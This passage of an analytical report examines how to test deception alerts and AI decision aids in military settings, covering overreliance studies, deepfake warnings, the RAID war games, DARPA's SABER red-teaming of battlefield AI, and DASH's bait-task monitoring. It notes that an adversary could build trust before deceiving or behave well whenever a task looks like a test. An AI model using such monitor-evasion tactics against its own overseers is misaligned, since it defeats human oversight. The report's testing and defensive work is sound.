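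In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of the time without AI and 6 percent of the time when they could consult it. In another experiment, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 points. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in much office software, with the share of declined answers falling from 35 to 1 percent.

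Rewarding correct answers and fining wrong ones helped only a little. With 10 cents at stake on each question, people shown automatic advice still declined to answer only 7 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for people without it. The participants did not know that the AI was usually wrong, so trusting it may have seemed reasonable, but a commander whose system has been deceived doesn't know either. Under a circuit-breaker, the commander is supposed to withhold judgement for a while, and these experiments suggest that people are much less willing to do so when an answer is already on the screen.

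### Making people think first

Designers have tried to prevent this by making people think before they can accept a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs, called cognitive forcing functions, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). About 200 online volunteers chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One design made people choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request.

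People followed wrong suggestions less often with designs that forced them to reflect than when the AI simply explained its suggestions. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. Shaw and Nave found that such people were already better at resisting a wrong AI, so forced reflection may be least helpful to the officers most likely to follow wrong suggestions.

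Pausing for 30 seconds on each of 1,000 recommendations an hour would take more than eight hours of staff time every hour. The same pause on 11 alerts would take less than six minutes. This is a reason to reserve forced reflection for alerts and a random sample of the other recommendations.

Extra human involvement can also make a decision worse. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The flight computer handles the launch better, and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. Extra human involvement may also lead to worse decisions in missile defence.

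Rewards combined with feedback seem to work better than rewards alone. In Shaw and Nave's third study, with 450 online participants, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected wrong AI advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others, and followed correct advice slightly more often. In the second study, a 30-second time limit made people less likely to reject wrong advice and find the right answer.

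In war, commanders are under time pressure and get little prompt feedback. They may not learn for weeks that a launcher they destroyed was an inflatable decoy. Exercises can provide prompt feedback because the organisers know which inputs are false.

### Fakes that persuade after a warning

People may accept an alert that a video is fake and still be influenced by what it showed. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed online volunteers in the United States a secretly filmed confession in which a fictional official admitted taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. Viewers then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), where 0 meant it was impossible to say.

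The table gives the average ratings in the second experiment, which had 275 participants.

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

A control group, for whom background noise hid the incriminating words, gave an average of −0.29. The specific warning thus removed a little under two thirds of the deepfake's effect. People who believed the warning still relied on the video. The warning also lowered belief in the real video, which shows that a false alarm can make people doubt genuine evidence.

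The vague warning reduced belief in guilt almost as much as the specific one, but it did not help people recognise the fake. In effect, it made them more doubtful of everything, which is often what an enemy wants.

These results have an innocent explanation too. The official existed only in the story, so viewers may have assumed that the experimenters had a reason for showing them a confession. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

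*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 1,250 British adults. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician. Among those who saw the video, whether they had been warned accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in guilt ratings. Warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than people who had seen no video.

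The researchers also gave the witness a foreign accent in one version, expecting it to make her less credible and the warning more effective. Viewers found her more credible instead, perhaps because flaws in an artificial voice are harder to hear in an unfamiliar accent. Designers should test such cues before trusting their intuitions.

Some of the lasting effect of a deception is emotional. PsyPost reported in May 2026 on experiments in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe that deepfakes of politicians were real, but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, but a commander might have acted on the false impression by then.

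A label that shows only where a message came from may do even less. In another experiment that PsyPost covered, 92 percent of participants believed a label identifying the source of a policy message as an AI or a person, but the label did not change how persuasive the message was. This may be reasonable, since an AI can make a sound argument, but it means officers shouldn't treat the label "AI-generated" as a deception alert.

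Telling people to be careful does not replace identifying the fake for them. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which only 21.6 percent of participants could pick the deepfake out of five videos, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

Members of the public judging fictional scandals are very different from a military staff, and tests such as the one that showed NATO planners a fabricated video are closer to the military setting. Still, the findings suggest that once a check confirms an input is false, the staff should rerun the assessment without it, preferably with an analyst who never saw it. Asking everyone to disregard what they have seen is unlikely to be enough. After an unconfirmed alert, though, the staff should continue to give the input some weight, because if only 8 percent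 of alerts are right, the flagged video is probably genuine.

### What an alert should display

An officer who receives an alert needs to know why the filter raised it, how likely it is to be right, which conclusions depend on the suspect input and what to do next. The table shows how an alert about a suspected decoy launcher might present this information. Researchers have tested only the first two items, the reason for the alert and how likely it is to be right, in a similar form.

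| Part of the alert | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The launcher has just moved, but its engine is cold | Tested with civilians, with disappointing results when used alone |
| Confidence | About 1 in 12 alerts of this kind is right | Tested with students and volunteers, with mixed results |
| Affected conclusion | Target 14 and the estimate of forces in the north depend on this image | Apparently untested |
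| Check to perform | Get a radar image before approving the strike | Apparently untested, though forced reflection is similar |

An alert should give a reason that the officer can verify, such as "the engine is cold" rather than "the image is anomalous". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments that added explanations, sources or signs of uncertainty to wrong AI answers, in tasks from nutrition to solving mazes. Explanations have a poor record as a safeguard. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which concluded that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that prompting people to verify the output works better.

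A confidence figure should come from the filter's record on similar cases, including tests against people trying to beat it. The cadets' response to the description of testing suggests that officers would use this information. The display should also explain what the absence of an alert means. An unflagged image might have passed three filters or come from a source that no filter covers, and officers will rely on both equally if they look the same on the display.

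Clark and Lewandowsky found that viewers who accepted that the video was fake did not fully revise their opinion of the official. An alert that lists every target and estimate based on the suspect image should help with this problem, because it would give the staff specific judgements to reconsider. The custody record could supply the list.

The check could follow the design in which people decide first. The alert could ask an analyst to record what the second sensor shows before it reveals the system's recommendation. Wording and colour may also matter. *Combating deepfakes* (Zheng, Gui and Ou, 2026) studied both in warning labels with 317 social media users in China, but it measured whether people intended to verify a video, not whether they did.

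A direct test would give staff officers a mix of honest and deceptive cases and randomly leave out parts of the alert. It would count the decoys they struck and the real targets they lost by waiting. It should run long enough for officers to get used to false alarms, and include deceptions that trigger no alert. Armed forces have the officers and the exercises to do this. But Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* found little evidence in March 2026 that the Pentagon was even monitoring how AI tools affected their users. A former senior military official suggested that this might be because of the rush to deploy the tools.

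## War games, exercises and red-team trials

In a war game, people play the enemy and try to win, so a deception filter has to cope with deceptions that its developers did not choose. Perhaps the most detailed public example is from 2005, when DARPA tested its Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) system against live opponents in simulated street fighting. RAID predicted an enemy's moves and warned of deception.

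### RAID and the nine feints

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments. In each game, a commander led 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles through a square kilometre of simulated city, with a mission such as protecting buildings or rescuing a downed aircrew. Five experienced wargamers controlled 20 insurgent teams and could use any tactics.

The same commander played each scenario twice, once with a staff of four experts who predicted the enemy's moves and recommended responses, and once with RAID doing this instead. The two games were several days apart, and their order varied. The enemy players did not know whether they were facing the staff or the software, and could not tell when interviewed afterwards. The organisers threw out a few pairs of games in which something had compromised the comparison.

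RAID's deception module considered the movements of enemy units, what the enemy would have to give up to carry out a deception, and what it would gain if the deception worked. *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations* (Kott and Ownby, 2005) describes one of the module's techniques, which searched for deceptions that might belong to a longer plan. When the module detected a possible feint, a move meant to draw attention or troops to the wrong place, it put an alert at the feint's location on the commander's map.

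The enemy players attempted nine feints. RAID identified four and the staff identified three, a difference that Ownby and Kott acknowledge is not statistically significant. If RAID faced all nine, the 95 percent confidence interval for its hit rate is 14 to 79 percent. The interval for the staff's three in nine is 7 to 70 percent. DARPA would have needed about 300 feints against each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between hit rates of 44 and 33 percent.

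It is also unclear whether RAID and the staff each faced all nine feints. They advised in separate games, so the feints may have been split between them. If so, both hit rates would be higher than they look and the intervals even wider.

The results include no count of false alarms for feints, although Kott and Ownby had listed predicted enemy actions that never happened among the errors to measure. Without that count, nobody can tell how often an alert was right. For example, if RAID marked four real feints and four ordinary moves, half of its alerts were right, but if it marked 36 ordinary moves, only one in ten was.

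The games were easier than war in that both sides could see the location, strength and movement of every unit. The enemy could not hide anything, so feints were the only deceptions available. A feint should be easier to recognise when the commander can see where the rest of the enemy force is, yet on the simplest reading of the figures both RAID and the staff missed more than half of the feints.

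RAID did better on the overall battle result, which the organisers scored by mission progress, enemy losses, friendly losses and harm to civilians. The table gives the average scores.

| Experiment | With RAID | With the staff | Pairs won by RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2005 | 82.0 | 79.2 | 6 of 9 |
| Second, later in 2005 | 75.5 | 72.3 | 5 of 9 |

Ownby and Kott call these results encouraging, but chance could also explain them. If RAID and the staff had been equally good, RAID would still have had about a 24 percent chance of winning at least 11 of the 18 pairs. In the first experiment, removing two games cuts RAID's average lead from 2.8 points to 0.5. There is stronger evidence that RAID predicted where enemy teams would go better than the staff did, with errors about half as large.

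Even a clear win would not have shown that feint alerts help, because the score also reflected RAID's predictions of movement and its recommended plans. Commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations. This was a sensible way to test the plans, but it meant the games could not measure how often a commander would choose to act on a warning, or what happened when the warning was wrong.

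The enemy players were skilled and adaptable, but they did not know when they were playing against RAID and had no chance to study how it recognised a feint. In one episode, RAID identified an enemy team on the commander's flank as cowardly, so the commander left the flank alone and kept advancing. The team never attacked. The organisers had told some enemy teams which emotions to act out, so RAID was classifying behaviour that its opponents had no reason to fake. An enemy who knew that the software identified timid teams could order a capable team to act timidly until the commander had passed.

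DARPA planned to make the later phases much harder. In the second phase the commander would start with information on only about a quarter of the enemy's forces, and the enemy could conceal its movements. Serving soldiers would replace the hired experts on the staff. The third phase would add decoys and civilians who created diversions, and would end at a physical training site in Louisiana.

These phases would have provided much better evidence on deception alerts, but no results on feints from them appear to be public. The programme ended in 2008, according to a draft of Wikipedia's *Real time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision making (RAID)*, and the US armed forces later funded a series of projects using its planning software. That funding shows continued interest in predicting an enemy's moves, but it is weak evidence that the deception module worked.

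### NATO planners and a fabricated video

A more recent exercise tested how planners act without an alert. In late 2025, the company Reality Defender made deepfakes for a NATO experiment with experienced operational planners. Rauschenbach, in *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, writes that the planners received detailed, verified reports showing no imminent threat, along with a fabricated news video. Under time pressure, they repeatedly disregarded the reports and ordered military action in a fictional region because of the video.

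Reality Defender sells deepfake detectors, and Rauschenbach, who heads its public-sector business, concludes that armed forces urgently need them. The post does not report how many planners took part, how many believed the video or how many separate decisions they made. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* repeated the story in February 2026 without adding figures.

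NATO Allied Command Transformation's *GLOW 2025* (2025) lists an experiment called "Cognitive Impact of Artificial Intelligence" at an event in Portugal that September. Three companies and eight supporting experts examined how AI influences the decisions of operators and commanders. This was probably the same experiment or an earlier stage of it, but NATO reported no results. The series ended with a demonstration in Istanbul in October. Neither NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) nor NCIA's *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025) mentions deepfakes in its account of that event.

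The story is plausible, given how strongly deepfakes influenced civilians even after a warning. But without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much the video changed the planners' decisions. People in an exercise expect a crisis, because exercises usually include one, so some planners might have ordered action without the video. Others may have reasonably resolved the conflict between the news broadcast and the written reports by assuming that the broadcast was more recent.

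The experiment also does not show that a detector would have helped, because Rauschenbach describes no planners who had one. A better version would randomly assign planners to four groups:

- The first would see only the written reports.
- The second would also see the fake video.
- The third would see the fake video with an alert.
- The fourth would see a real video of a real threat (within the exercise), with a mistaken alert.

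Comparing the first two groups would measure the harm the fake does, and the third would show how much of that harm an alert prevents. The fourth group matters because a planner who learns to dismiss every alarming video will also dismiss real footage of an invasion.

Larger exercises could provide enough people for this. Some 1,300 specialists from 29 countries took part in NATO's annual Cyber Coalition exercise, which ended on 4 December 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *NATO tests its cyber defenses with 1,300 specialists in Estonia* (2026). They had to investigate a hacked counter-drone system, judge the effect on operations and restore the system without stopping other activities. The programme also covered cognitive warfare, meaning attempts to influence how people perceive and decide. But the exercise was designed for training, and measuring a hit rate would also require someone to record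 what each participant knew and decided.

### Bait tasks for a surveillance team

Another approach is to keep testing the system while it is in use. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) simulated a surveillance team, including its human analyst. Ground robots photographed objects, an AI model classified them and the analyst helped with uncertain cases. An enemy could take over any member of the team, for example by hacking a robot or bribing the analyst.

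The command centre gives each member a trust score based on how often its results match those of the others. If a member's score falls below 0.3, the centre sends it a "bait task", which looks like ordinary work but has a known answer. A robot, for instance, might have to photograph an object that the centre has planted. The centre repairs or replaces a member that fails, for example by reinstalling a robot's software, retraining an AI model or bringing in another analyst.

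Under the most frequent attacks, the team completed most of its missions when it used bait tasks, while a team with no defences completed fewer than 10 percent. The exact success rate with bait tasks is uncertain because the paper variously gives it as about 60, 70 and 80 percent. In another test, with less frequent attacks but more vulnerable team members, the success rate was about 80 percent with bait tasks and 60 percent with the same defences but no bait.

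These figures depend heavily on assumptions. The researchers set each attack's success rate at 30 percent against robots, 10 percent against the AI model and 5 percent against the analyst. They ran 100 simulations of each design, which reduces the effect of chance but does not make the assumptions more accurate. The simulated enemy also did not learn to recognise bait, whereas a real one might behave perfectly whenever a task looked like a test.

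The trust score also reacts slowly. Under the paper's formula, a new member that disagreed with the others every time would complete about two dozen tasks before triggering a bait task. One that had first given 100 honest results could then give well over 100 false ones before triggering it. This favours an enemy who builds up trust before deceiving. Because agreement raises the score, a decoy that fooled four robots out of five would lower the score of the one that was right.

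A headquarters could test its deception filter by slipping known decoys into its own data and counting how many the filter flags. This would give it a current hit rate instead of one from a laboratory. It should run these tests at random times rather than wait for a low trust score. It would also need a reliable way to keep the decoys out of real strike orders, to avoid a repeat of the false missile warning of 1979.

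### SABER

DARPA is preparing to attack military AI in the field. Its programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is meant to create a model red team for the US military and test it on self-driving ground vehicles and drones. According to *SABER*, researchers have known since 2014 that they could manipulate AI by controlling its inputs, but have mostly shown this in orderly conditions unlike those on a battlefield. The risks to AI systems in actual operations therefore "remain largely unknown".

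Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the AI model. An enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the links that carry data between them. The red team will therefore be able to combine methods, such as using a printed patch together with a hacked sensor.

The programme has four stages and should last 24 months:

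1. The organisers spend four months planning the experiments.
2. Over nine months, the red team attacks ground vehicles in four exercises, beginning with tests that establish how well both sides perform.
3. The red team repeats the process with drones.
4. The organisers write up the methods that worked.

Several features of the SABER exercises would suit a trial of deception filters. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each exercise will last at least seven days, and the red team will learn from one assessment to the next. The team will have to deal with vehicles that carry several kinds of sensor. DARPA will measure the team's success partly by how it affects the decisions of a person supervising the vehicle, and will also count the computing resources the team uses.

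The red team will also work with four levels of access, from a "white box", where it can examine the system, to a "hidden box", where it knows very little. This could help show how much protection depends on secrecy. If attacks succeed 20 percent of the time with a hidden box and 70 percent with a white box, most of the apparent protection comes from the enemy's ignorance. If the figures are 20 and 25 percent, the system itself is robust, at least against that red team.

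SABER covers vehicles and drones with fairly small AI models for tasks such as recognising objects. It excludes large language models, so systems like Maven are largely outside its scope. DARPA also excluded work on defences, so the exercises will measure how often attacks succeed, but not how often a filter warns of them. Adding a filter to some of the vehicles would be a cheap way to measure both.

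No SABER results appear to be public yet. In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract that includes field tests. If the contract covers the whole programme, SABER will run until about May 2028. Even then, the public may learn little, because participants need a security clearance for the exercises and DARPA must approve anything they publish.

### How many cases a trial needs

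An armed force can test a filter without waiting for SABER. It first has to decide how many deceptions and honest cases to include, because small trials can be very misleading, as happened with RAID's nine feints.

Suppose a buyer wants to be 95 percent confident that a filter catches more than 90 percent of deceptions. A trial with 29 deceptions is enough if the filter catches them all, because a filter that catches exactly 90 percent would have only a 4.7 percent chance (0.9²⁹) of doing so. A trial with 28 would be slightly too small, because that chance would be 5.2 percent, above the 5 percent limit.

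The same reasoning applies to false alarms, but the test needs many more cases because the target is stricter. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 5 percent chance of passing about 3,000 honest cases without an alarm. The number of alarm-free honest cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate the buyer wants to rule out, so showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300.

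The filter can make a few errors and still meet the standard, but the trial then has to be bigger.

| Errors of each kind | Deceptions needed to show a hit rate above 90% | Honest cases needed to show a false-alarm rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 46 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 61 | About 6,300 |

The buyer has to choose a row before the trial begins. Otherwise, a supplier whose filter misses one of 29 attempts can ask for 17 more, then 15 more after another miss, and so on until the filter passes by luck.

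Many good filters would also fail the smallest trial. A filter that really catches 95 percent of deceptions has only a 23 percent chance of catching all 29, and a 41 percent chance of missing no more than two out of 61. A buyer who needs to avoid rejecting good filters will have to run a trial with more than 61 deceptions or set a less demanding standard.

These calculations assume that each case is independent. Sixty photographs of the same inflatable launcher are not 60 separate deceptions, because a filter that recognises the launcher once will probably recognise it again. Statisticians adjust for this with the formula

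effective number = n / [1 + (m−1)r]

Here n is the total number of cases, m is the number in each group of similar cases, and r is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the trial uses ten photographs of each of six decoys and r is 0.5, the 60 photographs give about as much information as 11 independent cases. A better trial would use more kinds of decoy at more sites, with fewer photographs of each.

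Collecting enough deceptions in war games is slow. RAID's valid results came from 36 games of about two hours each. If the nine feints were spread across all of them, one occurred about every eight hours, and collecting 29 would take about 230 hours of play. Organisers can speed this up by asking for more deceptions, but officers who meet a trick every ten minutes will become far more suspicious than they would be in a real headquarters.

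It is better to divide the testing into three parts. Software can process thousands of cases without deception from recorded exercises, where the organisers know what every vehicle was doing. A field trial with physical decoys and real sensors can measure the hit rate. Officers can then work through far fewer cases, most of them without deception, in a long exercise that measures what they do with the alerts.

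The cases without deception need as much thought as the deceptions. A filter will seldom raise an alarm on a clear picture of an ordinary truck in good weather, so a supplier could pass the false-alarm test with 3,000 such pictures. The trial should include faulty sensors, unfamiliar terrain, civilians in odd places and real units doing unusual things for good reasons. Where possible, each deception should have a matching real case. An inflatable launcher would be matched with a real one at the same site and time of day, and a feint with a real attack that begins in the same way. The enemy commander should record before the game starts whether the attack is real or a feint, so that nobody can call a failed attack a feint afterwards.

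### What each side should know

As in a good laboratory test, the red team needs full knowledge of the filter and time to practise against it. The organisers should count only the deceptions the team uses after practising, because a hit rate that included its early failures would measure how well the filter works against an enemy who is still learning.

Running the trial at several levels of access, as SABER plans to do, would show how well the filter works once adversaries know about it. A large drop in performance can be detected with few cases. If the filter catches 90 percent of deceptions by a red team that has never heard of it and 50 percent by one that has studied it, 17 deceptions at each level would probably be enough to detect the difference. Telling 90 percent from 80 percent would take about 200 at each level.

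The other participants should know less.

| Participant | Should know | Should not know |
|---|---|---|
| Red team | How the filter works and how it did in practice | Which officers have the filter |
| Officers using the system | That deception is possible, and how accurate the filter was in earlier tests | When deceptions will happen, or how many there will be |
| Judges who score the decisions | What the officers saw and did | Which officers were in which group, where this can be hidden |
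| Exercise control | Everything | |

The officers should not know the schedule of deceptions, because they could then pay attention only when one was due. Some days should have no deceptions and others several. The red team should also be free to provoke false alarms with activity that involves no deception.

RAID's paired games, which a separate team supervised to keep them fair, are a good model for the rest of the design.

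Even in a well-designed trial, the confidence level accounts only for chance variation in the results. Catching all 29 of a red team's deceptions is strong evidence that the filter works against that team, but weak evidence that it would work against a better-funded enemy with two more years to prepare. An armed force should therefore repeat the trial with new people, and again whenever the filter or the enemy's methods change.

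### Scoring decisions

To test whether a filter improves decisions, a trial should randomly assign officers to work with no filter, with alerts alone, or with alerts and a circuit-breaker, and then compare the results.

The next table gives invented results for three groups that each face 30 decoys and 300 real mobile launchers. The penalty for striking a decoy is 100 points. The last two columns give the total penalty if each real launcher lost adds 20 points or 50.

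| Group | Decoys struck | Real launchers lost | Total cost at 20 points | Total cost at 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 24 | 15 | 2,700 | 3,150 |
| Alerts only | 18 | 21 | 2,220 | 2,850 |
| Alerts and circuit-breaker | 9 | 60 | 2,100 | 3,900 |

The circuit-breaker prevents most of the strikes on decoys, so it would win a trial scored only on those strikes. It is the best choice if the penalty for a lost launcher is 20 points but the worst if the penalty is 50. It breaks even with alerts alone at about 23 points. Commanders should agree on these values before the trial, while they don't yet know which design the values will favour.

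The organisers should also record when and why officers made each decision. Officers may have struck nine decoys because the filter missed them, because the officers overrode the hold, or because the check wrongly cleared the targets. A better filter would help only in the first case. The second might call for different rules on overrides, and the third for a different sensor.

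## Systems in service and wartime cases

Some filters have dealt with real interference and errors for years, whereas trials last for days or weeks. The most useful public records come from satellite navigation, ship tracking and missile warning. Wartime cases are closer to the problem of a deceived commander, but accounts of them often leave out what the software flagged, who acted on it and whether an enemy had planned the error.

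### Satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive so weak that a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. Jamming masks them with noise, and spoofing replaces them with false signals.

Receivers can check for several signs of spoofing. The false signals may be unusually strong, or the time may suddenly jump. The signals may also all come from one direction, whereas real satellites are in different parts of the sky, though a receiver needs more than one antenna to measure this. An aircraft can also compare its satellite position with the one from its inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's movements without outside signals. An airliner's system typically drifts by a kilometre or two an hour, so a ten-kilometre jump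 in a minute is easy to reject, but a slow shift is harder to tell from ordinary drift.

Since 24 July 2025, Galileo, the European Union's satellite-navigation system, has offered a service called OSNMA that lets a receiver confirm that a navigation message came from a Galileo satellite (European Commission, 2025). The satellite uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message, and broadcasts the code. About 30 seconds later it broadcasts the key, which the receiver uses to recompute the code. If the two codes match, whoever sent the first one had the key while it was still secret. A forger can't invent a key, because each new key must lead back mathematically to one that the operator has signed. The receiver also needs its own roughly correct clock, because anyone can forge messages with a key once it is public.

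Receivers store no secret keys, so an enemy who captures one gains nothing that helps forge a message. But the code protects only the contents of the message, and a receiver calculates its position from when signals arrive, so genuine signals rebroadcast late can still mislead it. *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*, from the EU's space agency, EUSPA, describes the service as making spoofing much harder and helping users detect it, without preventing it. The agency also plans to add authentication for GPS navigation data, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA*.

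GPS interference has become common near war zones. Latvia's air navigation service recorded 26 cases in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). The service recorded 379 in the first four months of 2026, 5 percent fewer than in the same period of 2025. It thinks the interference is most likely connected with Russia's war against Ukraine. These counts don't separate spoofing from jamming, and better reporting may explain some of the rise.

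Spoofing can also set off other alarms. An airliner's ground-proximity system compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map, so a false position can trigger an urgent command to pull up when the aircraft is at a safe height. A Zurich researcher quoted in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) says about 900 flights a day encounter GPS interference. Pilots sometimes have to silence the terrain alarm, and Ron Hay, head of an international federation of pilots' associations, fears that crews will become desensitised and stop trusting it. His warning is based on experience as a pilot rather than on measurements of how crews respond to real alarms, but it fits the experiments on alarm fatigue.

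Pilots can recognise false navigation signals. In WTOP News' *Pilotos de avión alertan de un fenómeno cada vez más común* (2026), Hay says that the map and the time stop matching. Crews can then navigate by inertial systems, radar and ground transmitters. Airliners are mostly not the intended targets, because the forces that transmit the false signals are usually trying to stop drones and missiles.

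### Warships that were somewhere else

Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position and course so that other ships can avoid them. The messages have no digital signature, so they are easy to forge. In 2021 Bjorn Bergman, an analyst working with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, found false tracks for nearly 100 warships from European, Russian and US navies. He started with a few tracks that he knew were false, found a subtle pattern in their messages and searched a large archive for other tracks with the same pattern.

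Bergman then compared the tracks with satellite images. In September 2020, for example, AIS data put the British aircraft carrier *Queen Elizabeth* and several escorts near the Irish Sea, but an image of the area showed none of them. In June 2021 AIS data showed a British and a Dutch warship leaving Odesa at night and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but webcams showed both ships still in port. A few days later the British ship did sail close to Crimea, and Russia said it had fired warning shots. An officer who had learned from the false track to ignore AIS reports of this ship would have been wrong the second time.

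The messages were certainly false, but Bergman could not identify who had sent them. They might have been part of a plan to make the navies look aggressive, or a test of somebody's equipment.

This case was also an investigation rather than an alert. The satellites that provide free images pass over a given place only every few days, and clouds often block the view. A navy that wanted a warning within minutes would need its own radar, aircraft or satellites. The search was for messages resembling forgeries that Bergman already had, so it could easily have missed tracks that somebody had forged differently.

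### Missile warning

The United States watches for missile attacks with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and with ground radars, which detect the missile itself some minutes later. Commanders look for detections from both before they treat an attack as confirmed. US officers call this "dual phenomenology", meaning that the two types of sensor detect different physical effects.

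Missile-warning radars and satellites tend to fail for different reasons. In October 1960 a new US radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computers reported a missile attack. In September 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm before radar could confirm or rule out an attack, partly because the system showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to be much larger. The moon doesn't give off heat like a rocket, and sunlit clouds don't produce the radar echo of a missile. An enemy faking an attack would need to deceive each type of sensor in a different way.

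A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and waiting for the second sensor uses up several minutes of that time. A missile from a nearby submarine arrives much sooner, so the same rule uses a larger share of the warning time.

In the false alarm of 9 November 1979, the recorded exercise entered the computers that collected the sensors' reports, so the displays showed an attack that no satellite or radar had seen. Officers exposed the error by checking the data from the sensors directly. Commanders had sent up aircraft, which they could recall, but had taken no step that they could not reverse. Eurasia Review adds that none of the aircraft carried nuclear weapons and that no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status.

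Nobody was deceiving them, but an enemy who broke into the same computers could have fabricated both a heat signal and a radar track. A filter that used the merged display would have registered the two as consistent. A cross-sensor check should therefore take its data from as close to each sensor as possible.

### Egypt's exercises before October 1973

In 1973 Egypt repeatedly massed troops near the Suez Canal for exercises, and called up reservists and then sent them home. On 1 October it began what looked like another exercise. On 6 October its forces crossed the canal while Syria attacked Israel in the north.

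In April and May 1973, after signs that Egypt was preparing for war, Israel's army called up some forces and brought forward other preparations, at a cost usually put at about $35 million. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had thought war unlikely, and his reputation grew when no attack came. In October his staff again saw Egypt building up its forces but mostly took it for an exercise, and on 5 October they still considered war improbable. Israel ordered a general mobilisation only on the morning of the attack, after a well-placed spy had warned that war was about to begin.

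An invented example shows how exercises can weaken a warning even if analysts reason correctly and Egypt hides none of its troops. Suppose Egypt has a 1 percent chance of attacking in any given week, and its troops always mass beforehand. If they also mass in one peaceful week in 100, seeing them mass raises the chance of an attack to 50 percent. If Egypt holds exercises in one peaceful week in four, seeing them mass raises it to only 4 percent.

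At a 4 percent chance of attack, mobilising would still be worthwhile if being caught unready did more than about 25 times as much harm as a false alarm. It probably did, since Israel lost more than 2,500 soldiers in the war. But a government that followed this rule would have to mobilise about 13 times a year. At $35 million each time, this would cost over $450 million a year and repeatedly take reservists away from their jobs. Cheaper responses, such as strengthening the posts along the canal, would have been easier to sustain.

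Egyptian commanders later explained that the October exercise was a deliberate cover for the attack. Historians disagree about whether Egypt was bluffing in the spring. President Anwar Sadat later said it was, but there is evidence that Egypt seriously considered attacking then and postponed. If so, the costly alert was a reasonable response to a real danger.

The false alarms were also only one cause of the surprise. Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. Analysts who believed this might have dismissed the build-up even without the earlier exercises, so we can't tell from this case how much the false alarms contributed.

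Treating every exercise as a possible attack has its own dangers. During NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures. A later US intelligence review, described in Eurasia Review, concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise concealed preparations for a real attack, though it left uncertain how widespread this fear was.

### Decoys and a fake radio call in Ukraine

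On the night of 5 January 2025, a man in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk did not know who held a trench that Ukrainian soldiers were due to occupy the next day. He pretended to be inside it and radioed for help, expecting Russian forces to intercept the call. Two minutes later, according to his account in War on the Rocks, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers come out of a bunker with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, and begin to search the trench, so the Ukrainians knew that the Russians held it.

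The Russians seem to have done what a circuit-breaker requires. They sent someone to check a suspicious report, and the check gave away their position. Where possible, a check should therefore use a method the enemy can't observe, such as a sensor already watching the site. A strike planner has the same problem if a drone sent to inspect a suspected launcher alerts the crew that they have been found.

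The author says that he observed a human reaction and is only proposing an effect on automated classifiers. He also founded a company that makes decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. His account is still unusually good evidence, because the drone recorded the response within minutes and it is hard to think of another reason for the soldiers to appear just then.

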